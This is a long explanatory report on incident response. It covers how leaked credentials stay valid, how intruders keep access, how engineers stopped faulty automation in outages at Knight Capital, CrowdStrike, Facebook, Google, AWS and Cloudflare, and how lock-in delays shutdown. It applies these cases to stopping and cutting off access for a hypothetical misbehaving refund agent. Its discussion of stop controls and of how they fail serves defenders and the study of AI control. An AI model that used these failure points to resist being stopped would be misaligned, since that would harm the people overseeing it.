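Measurements of leaked keys suggest that missed credentials are common and that many stay valid for years. GitGuardian continuously scans public code on GitHub for keys, passwords and certificates that programmers have left in it, and for many types it can check with the relevant service whether the credential works. Its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) found that nearly 70% of the credentials it had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2025, and over 64% still worked a year later.

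GitGuardian also breaks the figures down by the year of the leak.

| Year of leak | Share still valid |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 64% |
| 2023 | 66% |
| 2024 | 70% |
| 2025 | 77% |

The table covers different groups of credentials rather than one group as it ages, but it is consistent with owners revoking a leaked key fairly soon or not at all.

GitGuardian sells tools for finding and managing leaked secrets, so alarming figures help its business. It doesn't state how many credentials it retested, and by its own estimate about a tenth of valid secrets pose little danger. It attributes the survival rate to teams that can't rotate keys without risking an outage and so do nothing. That is plausible, but the retest checked only whether keys still worked, not why nobody had revoked them.

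Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), university researchers with no product to sell, found something similar in *Keys on Doormats*. They searched about 10 million websites for credentials exposed to any visitor and tested them with harmless requests to the services, confirming that 1,748 worked across 14 services. These credentials had been public for 12 months on average. The researchers then emailed the owners, suggesting that they both remove the credential from the page and revoke it. They checked back daily for two weeks and once more after about six months.

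| Time since the first warning | Exposures still on websites | Credentials still working |
|---|---|---|
| Before the emails | 1,405 | 1,175 |
| 14 days | 706 | 865 |
| 172 days | 1,019 | 660 |

The two columns start from different totals, probably because three of the services blocked some of the checks. After two weeks, half of the exposures were gone, but only 26% of the credentials had stopped working. Many owners had evidently removed the key from the page without revoking it, so anyone with an old copy of the page could still use it. After six months, 56% of the credentials still worked. The number of exposures had risen again, which Demir and colleagues attribute mainly to owners accidentally republishing keys.

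In nine replies, owners described the exposed keys as harmless by design, but several of them did not know how much their keys allowed. Demir and colleagues also found that the most popular websites revoked keys less often than moderately popular ones. They suggest that a big site may use the same key in more places, making it harder to replace. The refund agent's shared payment key is hard to replace for the same reason.

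The daily check is worth copying because only a refusal from the payment provider proves that the refund agent's payment key no longer works. Deleting the agent's configuration file would remove only the shop's copy of the key.

### Forms of persistence

Even if every old credential is dead, an intruder may still have access through something they added or altered. MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, maintains a public catalogue of intruders' methods called ATT&CK, which groups them by purpose. Persistence is one of those purposes, and the catalogue describes it in terms of keeping access across restarts, changed credentials and other interruptions. For a responder, the methods fall into a few broad categories:

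- **Added accounts and permissions.** The intruder creates an account or gives an existing one more power, so that disabling the original account no longer shuts them out.
- **Automatic start-up.** Unwanted software runs again whenever a machine starts, a user logs in or a scheduled time arrives.
- **Altered trusted software.** A program that the organisation expects to see carries something extra.
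- **Device firmware.** Code sits in the built-in software that a device runs before its operating system, where an ordinary reinstallation may not reach it.
- **Keys that issue credentials.** Someone with a copy of the key that signs an organisation's tokens can make new ones at will.

ATT&CK lists forged credentials mainly under a different purpose, credential access, but they defeat revocation just as effectively. If the shop's database checks only a token's signature, it will accept a forged token for as long as it trusts the signing key. The issuer has no record of the forged token, so it can't cancel it. Some victims of the 2020 SolarWinds compromise had to replace signing keys for this reason.

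The refund agent's nightly job is an innocent example of automatic start-up, and an engineer can find it by checking the scheduler's list. An intruder's footholds are usually harder to find because the intruder hid them deliberately.

### When Barracuda told customers to replace the hardware

Barracuda sells appliances that filter a company's email before it reaches staff. In May 2023 it discovered that intruders had been exploiting a flaw in them since at least the previous October. It sent a patch to every appliance within a day or so and took further steps to contain the intruders. In early June it told customers with compromised appliances to replace them immediately, whatever patches they had installed. Barracuda estimated that about 5% of active appliances showed signs of compromise, and it offered the affected customers free replacements.

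The patch closed the way in but left whatever the intruders had already installed. Mandiant, which also investigated this case, found that the group reacted to the repairs within days by changing its software and adding more ways to keep its access. Customers could see little of what happened inside a sealed appliance, so most had no good way to confirm that theirs was clean. In August the FBI warned that the patches had been ineffective on compromised appliances and urged owners to disconnect and replace them.

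Restoring a backup of the old appliance's settings could infect its replacement. Mandiant reported later that summer that, on a small share of victims' appliances, the intruders had placed malware where such a backup would include it. Barracuda also advised customers to replace the passwords and certificates that the old appliance had held. A safe rebuild therefore needed settings from a trustworthy source and new credentials as well as new hardware.

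### Two rounds of removal from Cisco firewalls

The US government faced the same problem in 2025, and its first response turned out to be incomplete. On 25 September, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered federal agencies to deal with a campaign against two families of Cisco firewall, ASA and Firepower, which control traffic between an organisation's network and the outside world. Intruders were exploiting flaws that Cisco had not known about and altering a part of the device's memory that survives restarts and upgrades.

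CISA's emergency directive *ED 25-03* required agencies to find all the devices it covered and, by the end of the next day, send CISA a copy of the working memory of each internet-facing ASA hardware device. If the analysis found a compromise, they had to disconnect the device from the network but leave it switched on to preserve the evidence in memory, and work with CISA on the eviction. They had to update the software on clean devices immediately and permanently remove most of the oldest by the end of the month. Every agency had to send CISA a complete inventory by 2 October, whatever it had found.

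Some of the reports that came back were wrong because agencies had taken installing an update as proof that the flaws were fixed. CISA's *Implementation Guidance for Emergency Directive on Cisco ASA and Firepower Device Vulnerabilities* (2025) followed in November. According to the text reposted on a security company's forum by TripleHelix (*ED 25-03 Guidance for Device Updates and Patching November 12, 2025*, 2025), agencies had marked some devices as patched after installing versions that still contained the flaws.

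On 23 April 2026, CISA announced that it had analysed malware, which it named Firestarter, that survived patching and restarts on these firewalls. An intruder who had installed it could return without exploiting the original flaws again. Cisco said the malware sat in the operating system beneath the firewall software, so upgrading to the versions released in September did not remove it. As far as Cisco knew, the intruders had got in before customers upgraded. An agency that upgraded an already compromised device in September could therefore have had an intruder in it for another seven months.

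According to the September directive, the start-up check on Firepower models would detect the tampering known at the time. The malware announced in April affected Firepower models and several newer ones, and it hid in a different place. The check may have worked as designed, but it covered only the hiding place investigators already knew about.

Cisco's new advice was to erase the device and install a corrected version from scratch, rather than just apply another patch. After a confirmed compromise, it advised owners to distrust every part of the configuration, set it up again, and generate new passwords, keys and certificates. Cisco also described a stopgap that clears the malware without reinstalling, but advised against relying on it because it can corrupt the device's data.

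Cisco published a sign of infection to look for but warned that it might not appear if the malware took another form, so its absence was weak evidence that a device was clean. A week later, Cisco added instructions for ruling out false alarms, because a legitimate process could produce the same sign.

CISA updated its directive the same day it announced the malware. FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, gave providers until 29 April to complete the new steps and report back. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security also warned that the intruders' access could survive the September upgrade. None of this establishes how many devices carried the malware, or how many agencies had successfully evicted the intruders the previous autumn.

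### Midnight Blizzard at Microsoft

In January 2024, Microsoft disclosed an intrusion by a group it calls Midnight Blizzard, which the US and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. In late November 2023, the group guessed the password of an old test account that had no second login check. From there it took control of an old test application that still had extensive permissions in Microsoft's corporate systems. It used that application to create more applications, along with a user account to approve them, and gave the new applications access to staff email.

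Access persisted here through ordinary administration. Each new application had its own identity and grant, so disabling the test account would have left all the new applications working. There was no flaw to patch or infected machine to rebuild. Microsoft advised other organisations to review the permissions of every account and application, particularly applications that could read everyone's mail, and remove those that nobody needed. The forgotten test application resembles the dormant agent identities that South warned about.

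Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January and cut off the group's access to the mailboxes a day or so later. In March it reported that the group was using information from the stolen emails to get, or try to get, into other systems, and had reached some source code and internal systems. Some of the emails contained secrets that customers had shared with Microsoft. Password-guessing attacks had increased as much as tenfold between January and February. In April, CISA ordered the federal agencies whose correspondence had been stolen to search it for credentials and replace any that were exposed.

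Microsoft therefore had to deal with both causes at once, finding the applications the intruders had added and every credential they had read. Its public account gives no date on which it considered the eviction complete.

### When an inventory is enough

An inventory of credentials can be long, but it is finite, and a responder can check that the system now refuses each one. Most of the work is making the list complete. In these cases, the lists left out accounts that staff thought were idle, keys that only another company could revoke, and passwords in the text of support requests.

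A search for footholds has no such end point, because the responder doesn't know which footholds exist. Finding one gives little indication of how many remain, and a compromised machine may report false information about itself. Rebuilding the system avoids the need to find them all. The responder erases it, installs software from a source that the intruder couldn't have altered, and restores only data and settings that someone has checked. If the intruder could have copied a key that issues credentials, the organisation must replace it and make every system stop trusting the old one. Otherwise the intruder can issue themselves a credential for the rebuilt machine.

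Rebuilding everything takes a lot of work, as Cloudflare's month-long effort shows, so it helps to work out what the misbehaving process could change. The service account stolen at Cloudflare had administrator rights, which let the intruder create an account and install software. An account that could only read bug reports would have exposed their contents but given the intruder no direct way to do either.

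A complete inventory and a check of the queued and scheduled work should be enough if the shop's records confirm that the refund agent could not create accounts, change software or read signing keys, and there is no sign of an intruder. If the agent had administrator rights on its server and somebody else had been controlling the agent, the shop should rebuild the server.

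## What do past outages show about stopping faulty automation?

Outages caused by a company's own automation are a closer comparison than break-ins for a refund agent that merely has a bug. No intruder is hiding anything, and the engineers are allowed to change whatever they like. Even so, engineers at well-funded companies have taken 25 minutes to several hours to stop the fault, and up to ten days to repair the results.

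Six outages between 2012 and 2025 have public accounts detailed enough to compare what stop control the engineers had, whether it worked, and how long it took. A stop control is any function meant to pause, cancel or end a program's work.

As with the break-ins, published accounts can show how an attempt to stop a program goes wrong, but not how often. All six companies were large, and in five cases the main account is the company's own. AWS lists only seven post-event summaries from August 2019 to October 2025. The programs also followed fixed rules, so once engineers had found the fault, they could work out what the program would do next. An AI agent's next action is harder to predict, even after someone has explained its last one.

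### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a US brokerage whose trades made up about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, one of its programs spent about 45 minutes buying and selling shares that nobody had ordered, and Knight lost more than $460 million. These findings come from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying them.

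The program was a router called SMARS. It received a customer's order (the parent order) and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges and other trading venues until it had filled the whole amount. An old function in the router, Power Peg, used to count the shares traded and stop when the parent order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting step to another part of the router, so Power Peg would no longer stop when the parent order was filled. Knight didn't retest Power Peg after the change.

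In July 2012, Knight prepared the router for a new New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg. It also reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. Technicians installed the code in stages from 27 July, and one technician failed to copy it to one of the router's eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed the omission.

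Knight had a warning before trading began at 9:30. From about 8:01, early orders caused its systems to send a group of staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Once trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly while the eighth ran Power Peg. It rapidly sent child orders for each parent order, regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. It turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders had been filled, but that information never reached the router.

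Senior staff saw almost immediately that unwanted positions were piling up in an account for trades the system couldn't match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The monitoring screen didn't show limits or raise alarms, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also collected positions from other sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the unwanted ones came from.

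Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally or for guiding staff through a serious incident. It relied mainly on its technology team, who searched for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Incoming orders still carried the flag, which, without the new code, activated Power Peg on those servers as well.

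Going back to the previous version is a reasonable first response to a bad release, and it often works. It failed at Knight because the previous version was safe only while no order carried the flag. Before restoring last month's version of the refund agent, an engineer at the shop should find out what that version would do with today's queue.

Knight could have disconnected the router from the market without diagnosing the fault. The SEC concluded that the firm's technical staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. One of Knight's trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when their losses passed a limit, and a market rule required brokers to have controls that blocked erroneous orders. Disconnecting the router would also have delayed genuine customers' orders, which is a real drawback, but the eventual loss averaged about $10 million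 for every minute the router ran.

The SEC did not explain in its findings how Knight stopped the orders. By then Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and in other stocks it had sold about $3.15 billion more than it owned. The loss came from these positions, which remained after the router was stopped. Other investors had also traded at distorted prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume.

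Knight had a similar but smaller failure the previous October, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. It changed that system's controls and added an item to a checklist, but didn't ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case over the August losses. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

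### Withdrawing an update from machines that have crashed

CrowdStrike had a way to stop its faulty automation, and it worked as intended. The company sells Falcon, security software that runs on customers' computers, and frequently sends it small files describing new attack techniques. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a file with an error that made Windows crash. It withdrew the file 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Computers that came online after that were unaffected.

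The withdrawal did not fix many of the machines that already had the file. A computer had to stay online long enough to download the corrected version, and some crashed again before they could. For these, CrowdStrike's *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) gave customers a manual workaround. The news site The Stack put the number of affected Windows systems at over 8.5 million. Even if only a fraction of them needed manual repair, customers' own staff had a huge amount of work to do.

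Ten days later, on 29 July, the number of Windows computers running Falcon that were online was back to about 99% of its level before the update, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). That was close to a full recovery, since the number normally varies by about 1% from week to week. The recovery took well over a hundred times as long as withdrawing the update.

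The file did so much damage in 78 minutes because CrowdStrike sent it to everyone at once. New versions of the Falcon program went out in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The attack descriptions had neither safeguard, because they were meant to let CrowdStrike respond quickly to new threats. CrowdStrike relied instead on an automatic checker, which had a bug, and on the fact that four earlier files of the same type had caused no trouble. Afterwards it promised to release such files gradually, starting with a small group of machines. With a gradual release, a 78-minute response would have been fast enough to keep the file from reaching most customers.

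A study in the medical journal *JAMA Network Open* later estimated the effect on American hospitals. Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates* reports that at least 759 hospitals had some disruption to their digital services. The researchers counted 1,098 services with measurable disruptions and classed 239 as patient-facing, 169 as relevant to hospital operations and 58 as relevant to research. More than half fell outside those three groups, and a disrupted service did not necessarily harm a patient. Still, the figures give some idea of who is affected by a slow recovery. The hospitals hadn't written the file or chosen when to install it, and they couldn't withdraw it.

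### When the repair tools need the broken network

On 4 October 2021, a command disconnected all of Facebook's data centres before anyone could react. Someone had issued it during routine maintenance to measure the spare capacity of the private network that links them. A checking tool should have blocked the command but had a bug, according to the account that Facebook (2021) published the next day.

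An automatic precaution then made the outage worse. Facebook's DNS servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into network addresses, withdraw themselves from the internet if they can't reach a data centre. This makes sense when one location has a bad connection and others can take over. But with the whole private network down, every location withdrew at the same time, so no one outside could find the DNS servers even though they were still running.

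Facebook's engineers couldn't reach the data centres over the network, and their separate emergency connection was also down, for reasons Facebook didn't explain. Many of their tools for investigating outages didn't work without DNS. Facebook had to send people to the buildings, where security procedures delayed them and the equipment was hard to modify even in person.

During Facebook's 2021 outage, Krebs on Security (2021) relayed a New York Times reporter's account that employees' badges no longer opened doors. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, also cites news reports that staff couldn't get into data centres. Facebook's own account mentions strict physical security but no failed badges, so the badge failure remains unconfirmed.

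The outage lasted around six hours, according to Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021). Facebook defended the security hardening that had slowed its engineers, arguing that better security every day is worth a slower recovery from a rare accident. Johnny Young, a security specialist quoted by Communications of the ACM, was more concerned that a single faulty checking tool could expose the whole network. Facebook's argument is fair for locked doors and tamper-resistant routers, but it is much weaker for an emergency connection that fails along with the main one, because that connection is meant to work when the main one doesn't.

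The shop should ask the same thing about its own tools. If staff log in to the administration console through a service the refund agent can overload, or coordinate their response on a chat system it can disrupt, they could lose access to those tools when they need them. This is the usual argument for a separate stop path.

### An off switch, followed by a stampede

In June 2025, Google had an off switch for the code that failed. The code was part of Service Control, which checks whether requests to Google's cloud services are authorised and within the customer's usage limits. Google had added a new check on 29 May, with a "red button" to turn it off. On 12 June, at about 10:45 Pacific time, a policy change with some blank fields spread to every region within seconds. The new check couldn't handle them, so Service Control crashed repeatedly around the world.

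Google's incident report, which one of its customers reposted as Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), gives unusually precise times for the response.

| Time from the start | What had happened |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | Engineers were investigating |
| 10 minutes | They had found the cause and were preparing the off switch |
| About 25 minutes | The off switch was ready to roll out |
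| 40 minutes | The off switch was in place everywhere |

Conditions in this outage were about as favourable as they get. The engineers understood the fault in ten minutes and had a switch built for it, yet they needed another half hour to prepare the switch and roll it out. A responder with a "button" for an agent should know whether pressing it takes effect immediately or starts a deployment.

Smaller regions began to recover at that point, but one large region, us-central1, took up to about 2 hours 40 minutes. All the copies of Service Control there restarted together and overloaded the database they requested data from. Programs usually avoid this by waiting for a random and steadily increasing time before each new attempt, but Service Control didn't. Engineers had to limit how many copies could start at once and send some of the traffic to other databases.

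Other figures for the outage are longer. TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025) reposts Google's preliminary times, which show the other regions recovering after about two hours and the incident ending after three. Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025), a copy of the status updates, shows the incident open for 7 hours 27 minutes because some products had lingering problems. These figures measure different end points, and the shortest is for rolling out the switch.

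Customers had less information. The outage also took down Google's public status page, so the first official notice appeared about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers also lost their monitoring because it ran on Google's cloud. Ventrata, whose online checkout was failing, began investigating about 40 minutes into the outage and identified Google as the cause 18 minutes later.

Facebook had avoided a stampede four years earlier by restarting services gradually when its network came back. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. Its engineers knew how to restart gradually from regular drills in which they took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. They had never rehearsed the loss of the entire network, but what they had learned about restarting still applied.

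### Switching off automation at AWS

The AWS outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 began when a program got stuck. AWS uses automation to maintain the DNS records of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on. One component writes plans listing which machines should receive traffic, and three copies of another, the DNS Enactor, apply those plans independently.

On the night of the outage, one Enactor was running far behind and overwrote a new plan with a much older one. It had checked that its plan was current, but only at the start of the job. Another Enactor, clearing out obsolete plans, then deleted the old plan that was now in use. This left DynamoDB's main address in Northern Virginia pointing to nothing, and no Enactor could apply another plan.

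AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* puts the start of the disruption at 11:48 PM Pacific time. Engineers had traced the fault to DNS by 12:38 AM. By 1:15 AM they had repaired some internal tools, which had also failed and were delaying the rest of the work. The automation couldn't repair itself, so engineers intervened manually and restored the DNS records by 2:25 AM.

AWS also disabled the DNS automation worldwide. It lists this among its follow-up measures without giving a time, so the step was probably meant to prevent a repeat in another region and probably did little to end the outage. AWS planned to keep the automation off until it had fixed the flaw and added protections against incorrect plans. It doesn't explain how it maintained the DNS records in the meantime, which must have taken some work because services such as DynamoDB have hundreds of thousands of them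 in each region.

Repairing the database records ended only the first part of the outage. The program that manages AWS's physical servers has to renew a lease on each one every few minutes, and it had been unable to do so for over two and a half hours. When DynamoDB returned, the program tried to renew the lapsed leases, but there were so many that attempts timed out and went back into the queue, and it stopped making progress. Engineers had no established procedure for this. From 4:14 AM they limited the incoming work and restarted the program on selected machines, which emptied its queues, and by 5:28 AM every server had a lease again.

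A different automated system then began to do harm, and this time engineers stopped it by switching it off. AWS's load balancers spread traffic across many machines and automatically remove any that fail a health check. That morning, new machines were entering service before their network settings had arrived, so healthy equipment repeatedly failed its checks and returned, and the automation took working capacity out of service. Customers saw errors from 5:30 AM, and AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 AM. Engineers didn't disable the automatic removal until 9:36 AM, which ended the errors. They turned it back on at 2:09 PM, after the other systems had recovered.

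AWS does not say why it took 2 hours 44 minutes to switch off the automation after detecting the problem. Perhaps the engineers were reluctant to disable a safety feature during an outage, when they would normally have wanted it most. A responder could easily be just as reluctant to disable an agent meant to keep other systems running.

The outage also made it harder to revoke access. For about an hour and a half, many customers had trouble signing in to the AWS console, and the service that issues temporary credentials had errors too. If the refund agent had misbehaved that night, the shop might have been unable to log in and end the agent's cloud session. Customers also couldn't open support cases until 2:40 AM.

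Short-lived credentials also caused problems here. Some machines in Redshift, AWS's data warehouse service, couldn't refresh their credentials before they expired. That triggered an automatic process to replace the machines, which stalled because AWS couldn't start new ones. Staff restored the last of the affected warehouses at 4:05 AM on 21 October, more than 25 hours after the DNS repair. Expiry dependably ends an agent's access, but it also cuts off healthy programs whenever the issuer is down for longer than their credentials last.

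### The kill switch that caused an outage

Cloudflare filters website traffic with sets of rules. Each rule selects some requests and applies an action to them, such as blocking or logging. Staff can use a kill switch to quickly disable a rule that causes problems across the network. On 5 December 2025, while Cloudflare was rolling out protection against a newly disclosed software flaw, its staff used the switch on a rule whose action, "execute", runs another set of rules.

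Cloudflare had used the kill switch several times before, and staff followed a well-defined procedure for it, according to the post-mortem quoted in Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025). But they had never applied it to an "execute" rule. When staff disabled one this time, the code that put the results together failed because it looked for a value that didn't exist. Nearly every request to the affected websites returned an error.

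The outage ran from 08:47 to 09:12 UTC and affected about 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare carries, according to the trade publication Converge Digest. It affected only customers on an older version of Cloudflare's traffic-handling software who used its standard rules. Engineers stopped the outage by reversing the change that caused it, which in effect switched off the kill switch. Cloudflare reported that they identified the problem soon after the change and that all traffic flowed normally once they had reversed it.

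The switch had a good record, but only with other kinds of rule. Something similar could happen at the shop if engineers had tested the refund agent's off switch only while the agent was idle. A test with sub-agents running and refunds in the queue would be more informative.

Even a tested kill switch carries some risk because it needs to work everywhere at once, and this kind of instant global reach made the bad changes at CrowdStrike and Google so destructive. Releasing a stop order in stages would limit the damage from a hidden bug in the order, but would leave the original fault running in the meantime. One compromise is to try the switch on a small part of the system for a minute or two first, unless the fault is causing damage as fast as Knight's router did.

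Cloudflare had a longer outage, lasting about 2 hours 10 minutes, less than three weeks before. On 19 December, Cloudflare (2025) announced a programme called "Code Orange: Fail Small", which took priority over all its other work. According to Converge Digest, the company plans to remove "fail-closed" logic, meaning software that blocks traffic when one of its own parts breaks. Google likewise decided that Service Control should keep accepting requests if a check failed. Both decisions make sense for companies whose customers need their websites to load, but a checkpoint designed this way to hold back the refund agent's payments would let them through whenever it broke.

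### The gap between stopping and recovering

All times in the table run from the start of the fault. AWS has two rows because two separate pieces of automation failed there.

| Case | Time to detect | Time to stop | Time to recover | What the stop control depended on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Almost at once, after 97 unread warnings | About 45 minutes | No time given; the loss was over $460 million | Engineers finding the fault, as there was no procedure for halting the router |
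| CrowdStrike, 2024 | No time given | 78 minutes | About 99% of machines back after ten days | Each machine staying online to receive the corrected file |
| Facebook, 2021 | No time given | Nothing left to stop | About 6 hours | The failed network, then physical access |
| Google Cloud, 2025 | 2 minutes | 40 minutes | Up to about 2 hours 40 minutes in the slowest region; longer for some products | Rolling out a setting to every region |
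| AWS, DNS automation, 2025 | Almost at once; cause found after 50 minutes | Already jammed; switched off worldwide at an unstated time | 2 hours 37 minutes for the records; over 14 hours for the whole event | Repair by hand, with internal tools that had also failed |
| AWS, load balancers, 2025 | 1 hour 22 minutes | 4 hours 6 minutes | Errors ended with the switch-off; normal operation after 8 hours 39 minutes | Engineers deciding to disable a safety feature |
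| Cloudflare, 2025 | Soon after the change | 25 minutes | The same 25 minutes | Reversing the kill switch itself |

Cloudflare recovered as soon as it stopped the fault because the failed requests left nothing to repair and new requests worked. Other outages left problems that had to be fixed separately: Knight held unwanted shares, CrowdStrike's customers had a bad file on their computers, and thousands of leases had lapsed at AWS. A faster shutoff would have reduced the repair work in some of these cases, but some would still have been needed.

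The refund agent is more like Knight's router than Cloudflare's rule, because stopping the agent doesn't bring back money that has already gone out. The shop can estimate the checking work in advance by multiplying the number of refunds the agent could approve in the time it takes to stop it by the time a person would need to check each one. At one refund a minute and ten minutes per check, a 40-minute delay would create almost seven hours of work.

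Restarting needs as much care as stopping. If the shop held the payment queue and the nightly retry job for a day while engineers corrected the agent, then released both together, the payment provider would receive a day's refunds at once. Any that timed out would go back into the queue for another attempt, much as the leases did at AWS. The shop would do better to release a few checked refunds at a time and leave the retry job off until the queue is empty.

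## What makes an automated process hard to do without?

The engineers in those outages had every reason to stop the faulty program quickly. But when a business depends on a program, its managers also have a reason to keep it running, even after they know it is doing harm. Economists call this dependence lock-in and measure its strength by the switching cost, which is what an organisation pays or loses by moving from one product or process to another. Switching costs include the price of the replacement, but staff time, disruption and early mistakes often cost more.

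### Sources of lock-in

Shared credentials can link otherwise unrelated systems, as the payment key links the refund agent to three services that don't need the agent.

Other people may rely on an agent without the engineers knowing. The shop's warehouse might plan its shelf space from a summary of returns that the agent emails every morning. An organization can also depend on software through a supplier, as the hospitals that lost services in the CrowdStrike outage did. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) points out that software companies often build on one another's products, so a customer may not know that an application uses a particular AI model.

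Data formats and integrations (the code and settings that connect systems) make an agent harder to replace. If the fraud checks read a reason code that the refund agent attaches to each payment, a new agent has to produce the same codes, or someone has to rewrite the fraud checks.

Contracts can make removal expensive even when it is technically easy. A shop may have promised its customers refunds within two days, or agreed to pay the agent's supplier until the end of the year. Some regulated firms are legally required to plan how they would leave important suppliers, but many businesses don't read the exit terms until they want to leave.

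Staff can also lose the skill to do the work themselves. Budzyń and colleagues (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) studied four Polish endoscopy centres that introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. They compared 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI, some from the three months before its introduction and the rest from the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. But the study was observational, so differences in patients or workload could explain part of the drop.

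New staff may never acquire the skill. In a randomised experiment for the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior programmers to learn an unfamiliar code library, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz straight afterwards, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The experiment measured learning over a single session, not how well a whole department would cope if its AI stopped working. Still, a shop that hired its customer service staff after the agent arrived shouldn't assume they can judge a refund claim.

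Finally, the organisation may have no tested replacement. The shop could plan to process refunds by hand, but if nobody has ever done a full day's refunds that way, the shop doesn't know whether the plan would work.

### How switching cost leads to delay

Suppose the shop needs *T* hours to give the other three services a new payment key. Let *h* be the hourly cost of wrong refunds and *d* the hourly cost of leaving the three services disconnected. Revoking the old key immediately costs *d* × *T*, while waiting until the new key is in place costs *h* × *T*. Waiting is therefore cheaper whenever

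*h* < *d*

If the work on the new key takes 20 hours, wrong refunds cost $300 an hour and the disconnected services cost $1,000 an hour, revoking immediately costs $20,000 and waiting costs $6,000. A manager who compares these totals will probably reject an engineer's recommendation to revoke immediately. If the new key takes longer, both totals rise but waiting still costs less, so a slow team has no extra reason to revoke early.

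The weak point is *h*, because the harm from a misbehaving process is uncertain and can rise suddenly. The shop can use its own accounts to estimate the cost of a day without invoicing, but if an intruder has copied the payment key, it might lose everything in the account in the next hour. Part of the harm may also fall on outsiders who have no say in the decision.

The shop can often avoid the choice. If the agent has a bug, engineers can immediately end its program and hold the payment queue, then rotate the key the next day. This doesn't stop an intruder who has a copy of the key. If the agent had its own key, *d* would be zero.

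### DigiCert's 24-hour deadline

In July 2024 the certificate authority DigiCert had to revoke certificates that thousands of organisations were using. Before issuing a website certificate, an authority checks that the customer controls the web address. In one method, the customer publishes a random value in the address's DNS records (DigiCert, 2024). In some cases the value had to begin with an underscore, which prevents it from matching a real web address by chance, but DigiCert's system had left the underscore out.

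The missing character posed little risk, but the CA/Browser Forum's rules required an authority to revoke a certificate within 24 hours if it had not properly checked control of the address, even if the mistake was harmless. DigiCert counted 83,267 affected certificates and 6,807 customers, according to an update on Mozilla Bugzilla, a public site where authorities report their mistakes.

The times below come from the company's own report, Rowley's *DigiCert: Delayed revocation of 1910322* (2024).

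| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 July, 02:17 | DigiCert reports the fault publicly |
| 29 July, 22:36 | DigiCert has a list of affected certificates and gives customers 24 hours |
| 30 July, 11:33 | DigiCert learns that a customer is seeking a court order |
| 30 July, 19:01 | The court grants the order |
| 30 July, 19:52 | DigiCert postpones the deadline to 3 August |
| 3 August, 20:47 | DigiCert confirms that it has revoked all the certificates |

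DigiCert started counting the 24 hours when it had the list, 20 hours after its public report. Only one team could extract the data, and its members weren't readily available at first. Sending the emails also took time.

Alegeus Technologies, a DigiCert customer, runs websites where employees manage their health benefits. According to the German news site heise online, it sued DigiCert in Utah for breach of contract and won an order postponing the replacement of its certificates by up to seven days. DigiCert later confirmed that Alegeus had agreed to terms allowing revocation under the industry's rules. Courts can grant temporary orders like this one before hearing the other side. A slide presentation for the CA/Browser Forum (2025) lists what an applicant must show, including likely irreparable harm and a balance of hardship in its favour. A company that can't manage without what it is about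 to lose can show both more easily, so lock-in can strengthen a legal case for delay.

DigiCert also had a reason to be strict. A month earlier, Google had announced that Chrome would stop trusting another authority, Entrust, partly because Entrust had revoked certificates late (*Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation*, 2024). DigiCert initially refused every request for more time.

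DigiCert changed its plans after some operators of critical infrastructure said they couldn't replace their certificates without interrupting important services. Its status page describes talks with these customers and browser makers about extending the revocation deadline. Google's Chrome team replied that it had no authority to grant exceptions, that DigiCert was best placed to weigh the risks, and that a late revocation would need its own public report.

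The extension was meant for critical services, but many customers requested it once they knew that delay was possible. DigiCert had not recorded who had a serious reason, because it had been turning everyone down. On 1 August its staff gave up sorting the requests and extended the deadline to 3 August for everyone except customers who had already finished. Rowley thought most customers probably didn't qualify for the extension.

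DigiCert said the delay happened mainly because most organisations still replaced certificates by hand. Some customers never saw the warning, and others thought the email was a phishing attempt. Even some with automation couldn't finish in 24 hours. One participant in the public discussion argued that DigiCert should have revoked everything without notice, which would have left no time for a lawsuit, but customers would then have discovered the problem when their services failed.

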